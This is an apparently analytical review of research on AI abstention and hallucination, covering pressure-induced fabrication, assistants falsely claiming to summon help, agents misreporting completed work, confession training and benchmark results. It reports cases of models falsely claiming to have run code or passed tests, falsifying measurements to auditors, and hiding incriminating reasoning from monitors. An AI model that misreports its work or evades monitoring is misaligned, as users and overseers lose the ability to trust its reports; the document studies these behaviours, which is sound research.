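The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. In one academic prompt, several global companies have cut staff after adopting generative AI, and their AI spending correlates with the size of the cuts (r = 0.61). The question is whether AI causes staff cuts. The practical version leaves out the correlation, and the user asks how to structure an argument to a management meeting for using AI to cut staff.

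Okumura says the two versions have identical statistical content, but an appendix explains that the practical prompts deliberately leave out the figures. Since every prompt ran in a new session, the model had no data when it answered the practical prompts, and so no correlation to warn about.

The exception is a scenario in which both versions include the figure that consultants wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI. In the practical version, all ten replies from each of the two Claude models and GPT-5.5 were still cautious, as were four of Gemini's. The other five scenarios in the main experiment produced only one cautious reply among 200 to their practical versions.

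Okumura attributes the difference to the question in each prompt. This one asks how to judge whether to adopt AI, while the others ask for help with a plan. That may be right, but the missing figures could also explain the difference. A better test would put the same figures in every prompt and change only the question.

The academic prompts also told the models to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, the same phrase as in the follow-up. The recovery therefore shows that models can raise doubts about causation when someone brings it up. Okumura did not try a neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to think again.

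*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) provides better evidence that the request matters. Yin gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct claims with statistical faults, such as one based on a survey that many people hadn't answered. When the prompt asked whether the claim held, the model correctly rejected it 75% to 85% of the time. When the prompt contained the claim and "please act on this analysis", the model rejected the claim only 25% of the time. The study tested only one model on eight task templates and used other language models to rate the replies, but here the model could see the faulty claim in both settings.

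### Pain scores for neutral sentences

In most tests of abstention, a model might have had some clue that the researchers overlooked. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, largely ruled this out by giving models only transcripts of people reading standard sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." The 51 speakers each held one hand in cold or warm water as they read, and every few sentences they stated their pain on a scale from 1 to 10.

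The speakers read fixed sentences in random order, so the words could not depend on how much pain the speakers were in. De and Pavuluri also checked this by training the same simple classifier twice, once on the sound of the neutral sentences and once on their words. It detected pain with a score of 0.62 from the sound and 0.49 from the words, where 0.5 is chance. The word classifier ignored word order and rare words, so the random assignment is a stronger guarantee than this check.

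However, some guesses are better than others even when a transcript contains no information about the speaker. The lowest pain level accounted for 46.9% of the recordings, so a model that always answered 1 would be right nearly half the time.

The researchers asked seven models to give a pain score or abstain, and to state their confidence. Under ordinary prompts, six abstained on at least 99% of the neutral sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91%. When the speaker had said the score aloud, all seven gave the right score at least 93.9% of the time, so they were not abstaining on everything.

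The researchers then tested one neutral sentence per speaker under three kinds of pressure, each worded three ways. In the first, a doctor urgently needed a rating; in the second, the patient's notes already mentioned significant pain; and in the third, the user suggested a score of about 8. The table gives results for the first kind and, in the last column, the third. A "confident score" is one the model gave with at least 70% confidence. All figures are percentages of trials.

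| | Abstained (range across wordings) | Confident score | Confident score after the user suggested 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 (92–100) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 (90–100) | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 (29–100) | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 (14–92) | 15 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 (18–100) | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 (29–45) | 53 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 (0–45) | 76 | 99 |

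Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 29% of the sentences under one wording of the doctor's request and on all of them under another. A test with only one wording could therefore have made the same model look completely reliable or mostly unreliable.

### Hedged scores and confident fabrication

In the published example, the doctor tells the model that abstaining "is not an option in this workflow" and demands its best estimate. A model that gives a number is following instructions, so De and Pavuluri also looked at its stated confidence.

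When Haiku gave a score under this pressure, its average stated confidence was 16%, compared with 77% for Gemini. The abstention rate counts both as failures, even though Haiku came close to admitting ignorance while Gemini presented guesses as fact. In one case, a model gave the words "10 inches" a pain score of 10 with 100% confidence. GPT-5.2 was much more cautious. In another test that varied the patient's stated ethnicity, every score it gave was a 1, which is also the best guess for these recordings.

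De and Pavuluri conclude that confident fabrication was robust in only two of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. That holds for all three wordings of the doctor's request. But when the user suggested a score of 8, GPT-4o mini gave confident scores far more often than Gemini did, and only Llama did badly under both kinds of pressure.

Other research also suggests that models are vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested 19 models on judging claims. An appeal to authority cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3%, while another model was most sensitive to being asked whether it was sure. The study measured accuracy, not abstention, but it is another reason not to judge a model by its response to only one kind of pressure.

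The confidence figures are also self-reported, so they may not match the models' internal uncertainty. If a hospital's software stored the score without the confidence figure, a hedged guess would look the same as a measurement.

### Assistants that claim they can call the police

A model can also make false claims about what it can do. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, tested this by giving eight models a role, such as assistant at a water park, without specifying their capabilities. The models then dealt with a dispute or an injury. In some sessions, one person described what had happened and asked for help, while in others the people involved argued in front of the assistant.

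The models had no way to contact anyone, but often wrote that they would call the police or send paramedics. An assistant on a plane offered to "gently fan your arm with my hand". Lee calls such claims protective capacity hallucinations. A reply that told the user to find a member of staff did not count, but "do you want me to call the staff?" did, because it implies that the model can call them. The rates therefore combine offers of help with claims that help is already on its way, although those claims could do more harm.

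The table shows the percentage of sessions with such a claim. The first two columns average six situations in a water park, bar, restaurant, park and library. The last column averages two violent conflicts between partners in which both partners spoke.

| | Venue, one person | Venue, several people | Partner conflict, both speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 97 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18 | 100 | 20 |
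| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 18 | 77 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 93 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 48 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48 | 98 | 29 |
| Mistral Large | 4 | 81 | 6 |

The severity of the situation does not explain the pattern. Claude claimed powers it lacked in 92% of sessions where two library visitors argued over a book and nobody was hurt, but in 10% of sessions where one partner had attacked the other with a blade.

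The sessions with several people also included instructions for formatting the reply, so the number of speakers may not be the only reason for the higher rates. Lee used just one wording for each situation.

### Why partner conflict might be different

Lee's explanation is that developers train models to help everywhere, but that only certain well-known areas of risk, such as partner violence, come with training on what to do when the model can't act. In those areas, a model has learned to refer people to a crisis line or other services. It has learned no such response for a water park, so it makes up an action.

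The hotline referrals partly support this. When only one partner described the conflict, each of the eight models mentioned a crisis hotline in 76% to 100% of sessions, and none claimed powers it lacked. But when both partners spoke and one had used a blade, GPT, Grok and Llama never mentioned a hotline and still made no false claims, so hotline referrals can't have replaced the false claims in those three models. They may have told people to call the emergency services themselves, which Lee did not count separately.

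The settings also differ because a water park has staff and security guards whom a real assistant could alert, while a couple's argument usually does not. An offer to call them therefore fits the assistant's role at the water park. Lee could separate the two explanations by testing a venue with no staff, or a partner conflict in a hotel where the model is the reception assistant.

Lee recommends that developers tell models what they can and can't do in each role, but did not test such an instruction. It might not work for every model. When a crew member on a plane asked for help with a passenger's burn, Grok described itself treating the burn in all 100 sessions. Lee suspects that Grok took the conversation as role-play.

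### Does helpfulness training cause these shifts?

Okumura, De and Pavuluri, and Lee all tested finished models. Lee acknowledges that "helpfulness pressure" is an interpretation of the results, not something the study measured.

To test the explanation, researchers would need copies of one model from before and after training for helpfulness, and would have to give both copies the same evidence in a neutral setting and in an advice setting. If $c$ is the share of replies that admit the relevant limit, the effect of training on the shift is

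$$(c_{\text{neutral}} - c_{\text{advice}})_{\text{after}} - (c_{\text{neutral}} - c_{\text{advice}})_{\text{before}}.$$

A positive result would mean that training had widened the gap. Training a third copy for the same length of time on data that did not favour helpfulness would show whether further training of any kind has the same effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, in a task where the model gave shopping advice. When the model had no information about a feature the user wanted, it admitted this 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards, while claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it had become less likely to report the facts, but not much more confused about them.

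This is strong evidence that rewarding satisfaction can remove admissions of ignorance from advice. But the researchers did not include a neutral setting, so admissions might have fallen just as much there. Rewarding immediate satisfaction is also cruder than typical preference training, where the effect depends on what raters reward. *AbstentionBench* and *Stick to What You Know* found that abstention rose after preference training in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models.

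An experiment on reassurance comes closest to the full comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. On plain questions, the warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals. When the user also expressed sadness, the difference was 11.9 points, so training widened the gap in error rates between the two settings by about 5 points.

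Copies of two of the models, trained on the same conversations in a cold style, made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. That makes warmth a more likely cause than fine-tuning in general. But the study measured errors, and a model can make more errors without abstaining less. Warmth is also only one part of what developers mean by helpfulness. *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026.

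Training can also remove the gap. After Yin trained the Qwen model on about a thousand examples of correct responses to sound and faulty claims, the model rejected the faulty ones every time, even when told to act on them. It rejected 1.1% of sound claims, down from 8.9% before the training. A copy trained on the same replies attached to the wrong prompts rejected 91.1% of sound claims. The test used the same types of task as the training, so it is unclear how far the improvement would transfer to other tasks. The result also does not show what caused the original gap, because training could remove it even if training for helpfulness had not caused it.

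### When an adviser should commit

Some of these shifts may not be faults. People ask for recommendations because they have to decide something, often before anyone knows the answer. Suppose that trying a new tool takes one hour and saves five hours if the tool works. The trial is worthwhile on average if the chance that it works is above 20%. At 30%, an adviser can reasonably recommend the trial while believing that the tool probably doesn't work.

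Telling the board that the tool works would be a hallucination, but recommending the trial is not. Okumura's scoring does not separate the two, because a sensible plan that makes no causal claim can score as low as a false claim. In one practical prompt, the user's supervisor has already ordered the department to adopt AI, and the user needs an implementation plan, so an explanation of confounding would be of little use. The objection is weaker for the three prompts where the user wants to persuade a board or committee, since the model may have to assert benefits that nobody has shown.

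Yin's scoring is strict in a different way, because it counts a plan that ends with a disclaimer as a failure, even though a recommendation with a clear warning might be what the user needs. It would be fairer to score separately whether the reply recommends something, whether its factual claims have support, and whether it mentions the doubt that could change the decision.

By that standard, a pain score with 16% confidence is a defensible reply to a doctor who insists on a number, although abstaining would be safer. The expectation that advisers give definite answers can't excuse Lee's cases, because someone who believes the assistant has called an ambulance may not call one.

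## Agents that report work they have not done

The assistants in Lee's experiment had no tools, so any claim that they had called an ambulance was false. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, can often do the work it describes, but the user may have only its report as evidence that it did. An agent abstains by reporting "I could not do this". The equivalent of a hallucinated answer is a false completion report, such as a claim that all the tests pass when the agent never ran them.

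### When a false report pays

Suppose an agent gets a task that it cannot complete. An honest admission earns $h$. A claim of success earns 1 if the checker accepts it and $-L$ if the checker catches it, which happens with probability $d$. The false claim earns $(1-d) - dL$ on average, so it beats the admission when

$$d < \frac{1-h}{1+L}.$$

With $h = 0$, this is the abstention threshold with the chance of getting past the checker in place of the chance of being right. If caught false reports and admissions both earn nothing, a false report has the higher expected reward whenever the checker might miss it. To remove the incentive, the checker has to catch at least half of the false reports when $L = 1$ and at least a quarter when $L = 3$. A developer can also reduce the incentive by raising $h$. If admitting failure on an impossible task earns as much as success, a false report can never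 earn more.

A program that grades maths answers can check everything the reward depends on. An agent's work is harder to check, because the grader may be able to run the finished code but not tell whether the agent compared three suppliers or read the whole contract. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes the problem partly to fallible graders, which models may learn to trick because successful attempts earn a high reward.

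### What o3 claimed to have done

The best-known early evidence concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. That month, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. In one conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

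The researchers suggested several causes, including rewards for correct outcomes. Another was that the system discards o3's reasoning after each reply. If a user then asks how o3 arrived at a number, the model can no longer see that reasoning and may make up a plausible account. The researchers searched for conversations in which o3 made false claims, so their report doesn't show how common such claims were in ordinary use.

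### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made false claims about what it had done or whether it had finished a task. OpenAI measured this with tasks that it had made impossible to complete. One test used chart questions from the CharXiv benchmark with the charts removed. In another, the model had to answer questions that required web browsing, but its browsing tools were broken. A third test used coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove. OpenAI also ran a monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning, on a sample of real conversations.

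The table shows the percentage of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The figures for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, so changes to the tests may explain some of the differences.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87 | 9 | 34 | 54 to 89 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
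| Impossible coding tasks | 47 | 17 | 18 | 26 |
| Real conversations | 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

OpenAI changed the reward between o3 and GPT-5. It gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return error codes, or deleted something the request depended on, such as an image.

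The three tests with impossible tasks use the same kinds of obstacle as this training. GPT-5's rate was lower than o3's by 64% on coding, 82% with broken tools and 90% with missing images. OpenAI also tested both models on *AbstentionBench*, whose questions are less like the training tasks. Recall there rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for GPT-5, so the share of missed abstentions fell by 16%. This pattern would be expected if the habit carried over only partly, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

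OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5 gives up on similar tasks that it could have completed, so the results can't rule out this form of over-abstention. A developer who rewards a model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task also has to know which training tasks are impossible. Otherwise, the model can earn the reward by giving up on hard but possible ones.

The monitor's figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. In a validation set, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. If those rates held in real conversations, false alarms and missed cases would roughly cancel out. But if deception is rarer in real conversations than in the validation set, false alarms will make up a larger share of the flags.

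### "Only output an integer"

GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images far more often than GPT-5.1 did, instead of admitting that the images were missing. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer". When GPT-5.2 could not both follow the format and decline to answer, it followed the format.

That explains only part of the relapse. With strict requirements, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the questions, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With lenient requirements, it answered 54%, compared with 34.1%. GPT-5.1's rate was nearly the same in both cases, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent an answer. But developers often want a bare number that a program can read, and a model that follows such instructions more reliably is in most respects a better product. Letting the program accept a value such as "no image" would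 remove the conflict.

GPT-5.2's higher deception rate on the coding test is harder to interpret because it includes some misplaced effort. Some tasks didn't match the code the model was working on, and it tended to respond by writing an entire codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model was trying in good faith to do what the user asked and wasn't claiming success at something it had not attempted.

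### Reasoning training and invented tool calls

OpenAI's cards compare finished products, which differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes false reports. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested one possible cause, training that improves reasoning. Each request in its tests needed one of 296 specific tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. The model had no tools in the first test and one irrelevant tool in the second, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether the reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

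The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, with the same data, reward and settings. Only one copy had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool. The last two rows show attempts to repair that copy. The first two columns of figures are hallucination rates in percent, and the last is the average reward on held-out tool-use tasks.

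| | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning itself. The comparison supports this conclusion, but the copy that reasoned also gained much more reward during training (0.23 against 0.06), so it may invent more tools simply because training changed it more. Per unit of reward gained, the rise in invented tools is still about twice as large for the reasoning copy, but the two don't necessarily rise in proportion.

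Other controls count against simpler explanations. Training on GSM8K's maths problems also raised both hallucination rates steadily, although it involved no tools, so the model had probably not just overlearned the habit of calling them. The model also does not seem to have become much worse at following instructions generally. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, while its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

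The evidence from other models is more mixed. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model invented tools in 74.3% of cases where it had none. The rate for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B assistant was 34.8%, but this is not a before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek started from a maths-specialised version of Qwen. In Qwen3, users can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. When the models had no tools, switching it on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion one, or about 4 and 11 extra requests out of 296. When they had an irrelevant tool, the rates rose from 36.2% to 56.8% and from 46.6% to 50.7%.

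The test with the irrelevant tool may also exaggerate the problem. Its system prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think first "and then conduct function calling". A model that called the calculator for a weather question was therefore partly following instructions, much like GPT-5.2 with its integers. The no-tool test had no such instruction, so the jump to 90.2% there is more convincing.

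Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after the maths training. Those of maths problems hardly changed, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for requests that need tools the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. This suggests that maths training disturbs how the model processes unrelated requests, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the cause.

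### The price of the remedy

Warning the model in the prompt not to use tools it hadn't been given had almost no effect. DPO worked better. In its training pairs, the preferred response was an admission if the right tool was missing, and a correct tool call rather than an evasive refusal if it was available. DPO reversed about 62% of the increase in invented tools, but the model also lost about 48% of its gain in task reward.

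The researchers call this trade-off unavoidable, but they tried only two remedies on one 7-billion-parameter model, which is too little evidence for that claim. They applied DPO after reinforcement learning had taught the model to call tools at every opportunity. OpenAI included impossible tasks in GPT-5's training and said the model, which was also more capable than o3, made far fewer false reports. The GPT-5 result isn't a controlled experiment either, but it casts doubt on whether a model has to give up half of its gains from training to be honest about missing tools. The obvious next step would be to repeat the tool-use training with some tools missing and reward the model for noticing.

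### Mistakes and lies

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not it does so intentionally. In the missing-image test, any attempt to answer counts as deception, whether the model fails to detect that the image is missing or detects this and conceals it. The remedies differ, since the first failure calls for better checking and the second for an incentive to report the missing image.

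A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defines lying more narrowly, as making statements that the model believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies a similar idea by scoring accuracy and honesty separately. It tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a prompt pushes it to. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure despite high scores on ordinary truthfulness tests.

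Some false reports are hard to explain as mistakes. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests by Apollo Research in which GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid a regulatory violation, though it deceived less often than o3. The system prompt had given the model a goal, and wording such as "nothing else matters" made deception much more likely. These results show that a model can falsify a report to pursue an assigned goal, but they don't show that the same process produces a false "all tests pass" in an ordinary coding session.

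The monitor that reads a model's reasoning gives the best evidence on ordinary use, because it can compare that reasoning with what the model wrote to the user. But its categories mix false claims about tool results and background work with other problems, including made-up facts and answers worded more confidently than the reasoning behind them.

### Confessions

Rewarding admissions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, combines honesty and task completion in one score, where the two can conflict. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for separating them. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession that reports whether it broke any instructions or took unintended shortcuts. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

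Four of the OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare rewarding confessions separately to an "anonymous tip line" where informants report their own wrongdoing and keep the proceeds. An agent that cheats on a task and then confesses collects both the task reward and the confession reward. Suppose an honest confession earns 1, and the grader catches a dishonest one with probability $q$ and gives it nothing. A dishonest confession then earns $1-q$ on average, so honesty is better whenever $q > 0$. The task reward doesn't affect this comparison because the agent keeps it either way. In an ordinary final report, by contrast, an agent can lose the whole task reward by being honest.

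OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, to write confessions, and tested it on hallucination, instruction following, scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring). The model often admitted in the confession what it had concealed in the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it broke the rules and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

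That figure counts all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If it misbehaved in half of them, it confessed to 91% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in a fifth, it confessed to only 78%. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest, which means that much of the model's honesty when asked separately was there before the training.

VentureBeat's *The "truth serum" for AI* reports that most failed confessions came from confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, rather than concealment. A model also can't confess to making up a claim that it treats as true. The method should therefore work better for false completion reports than for factual hallucinations. An agent can check whether it ran the tests by looking at its record of tool calls, but that record won't show whether a half-remembered birthday is right.

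A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* expects the advantage to fade as models improve. If a capable model cheats in a way the grader can't find, its denial in the confession is as hard to check as the original work. In the formula, $q$ is then zero, and training no longer favours honesty. The commenter accepts that the method can help while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed.

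Confessions also don't stop the false report from reaching the user. They help only if someone reads them or a program acts on them.

### Tests of newer models

In the March 2026 card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI kept the deception tests from GPT-5 and added tests for two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. A fixed set of tests can miss new kinds of misreporting, and these two behaviours may help explain why GPT-5.1's deception rate in real conversations was so high even though it did about as well as GPT-5 with broken tools.

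OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two measures of false reports. The first is how often the model makes misleading statements in the final message of a coding task, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or work still under way. The second is how often the model fails to mention that it has no search tool when given a question that needs a web search. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often.

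OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions that normally discourage it in OpenAI's products, so the rates are higher than users should expect. The comparison between the two models is more useful, although OpenAI reports in the same card that some of the models' behaviour in tests may depend on whether they recognise that they are being tested.

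OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. These flags cover more than false reports, and OpenAI assigned them by judging the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the fall may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. The two tests of false reports don't have this problem because they examine the final message. If models' reasoning becomes less revealing, the monitor that produced the figures for real conversations with o3 and GPT-5 will also become less reliable.

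Anthropic measures something similar to OpenAI's coding test. Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other recent models still had individual failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists lapses by that model, including claiming to be watching over code changes when it wasn't and fabricating a verification.

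*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined sessions with real users. A language model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had oversold its work and whether the case was severe, for example because it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The model flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 transcripts from Transluce. These rates differ eighteenfold, so neither can be taken as the rate for coding agents in general.

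## What released assistants do when they do not know

The experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning show that a developer can push a model towards guessing or abstaining. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each shifted the balance between the two from one released model to the next, and not always in the same direction.

### A ranking without numbers

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). As Kalai and colleagues note, it ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it does not specify how confident a model should be before it answers.

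The balance between guessing and admitting ignorance can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some fixed rules and some defaults that users or developers can override, since no default suits everyone. The developer of a quiz app, for example, might reasonably want a guess every time. One sentence in the prompt made GPT-5-mini guess at nearly every SimpleQA question.

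Anthropic fine-tunes Claude to follow a set of principles called Claude's constitution, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a report on one of the company's 2026 models. Testing is the surest way to find out how confident any of these models has to be before it answers.

### How AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark on most major models soon after their release. Jackson and colleagues introduced the original version in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. They had a language model write the questions from academic and industry sources. The tested models answer from memory, without web search or other tools, and another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct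 or not attempted.

The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued against accuracy scores for much the same reasons as Kalai and colleagues, but accepted that failed attempts can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature.

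If $A$ is the share of right answers and $H$ the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly), the share of wrong answers is

$$W = H(1-A).$$

Some of Artificial Analysis' announcements give the main score $S$ and the hallucination rate but not the accuracy. Since $S = A - W$, the accuracy is then

$$A = \frac{S+H}{1+H}.$$

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86% (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). Out of every hundred questions, it answered 37 wrongly and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on only 6.

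Claude Opus 4.7 came out in the same month. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) reports a score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%, so its accuracy was $(0.26+0.36)/1.36$, or about 46%. The table shows results per hundred questions for these models and two others. All shares except GPT-5.5's accuracy are calculated from the published scores and rates, and rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

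| | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 47 | 33 | 21 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 |

GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers than Opus 4.7 and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better source only if a wrong answer does less than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini gave nearly as many right answers as GPT-5.5 and 15 fewer wrong ones, so it is better than GPT-5.5 unless wrong answers are almost harmless. It is also better than Opus 4.7 unless a wrong answer does more than three or four times as much harm as a right answer does good. At $L = 3$, all four models would have done better by never answering.

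Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 70% of the questions, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6, and Artificial Analysis found accuracy largely unchanged. Anthropic seems to have removed about 13 errors per hundred questions while losing almost no right answers. The consistency check in the four-model SimpleQA test was less efficient, since it removed three of Claude Opus 4.5's right answers along with ten wrong ones.

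However, a new model may also know more than its predecessor. If Opus 4.7 could have answered 50 questions correctly when forced to guess, it declined to answer about 4 that it would have got right, and its extra knowledge hid the loss. The published figures fit both explanations. Forcing both models to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would show which is right.

### OpenAI and Anthropic change places

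By September, the two companies had moved in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8% of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's more expensive line, attempted 93.4%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.1 was more accurate than the earlier Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%).

Errors rose only slightly, from 22.0 questions in a hundred with Fable 5 to 23.8 with Fable 5.1, though the change looks like a large step back in honesty. The new model also gave 1.8 more right answers per hundred questions, so its overall score stayed the same. At any penalty above $L = 1$, Fable 5 scored higher.

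OpenAI's models became more cautious. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. On the September leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' test, Astra scored 44 and 43 overall at two other settings. If its score at maximum effort was about the same, then out of every 100 questions Astra got roughly 62 right and 19 wrong, compared with 58 right and 38 wrong for Sol.

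Astra and Fable 5.1 scored nearly the same, but Fable gave about 5 more right answers, some of which may have been guesses, and about 5 more wrong ones.

### Gemini 4 and the revised test

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy. It also corrected or clarified some questions and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the old one.

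On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. These figures imply the following counts per hundred questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

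Fable's extra 9 right answers came with about 17 extra wrong ones, so Carbon is better if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a right answer. Of Carbon's answers that were either right or wrong, only 7% were wrong. Its score would still be positive at $L = 9$, while Fable's would be far below zero. Without the consistency check, the models in the SimpleQA test all had negative scores at $L = 3$, though that test used different questions. Carbon also differs greatly from Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, which left only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered.

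Carbon scored 54, and most of the gap between that and 100 comes from questions it did not answer or answered only in part. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score to mean that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts, which is fair if "reliable" means having the answer. But a user can deal with an admission of ignorance more easily than with a false answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' measure, at 4%, although the article's headline reports a claim that Carbon is the least likely model to hallucinate.

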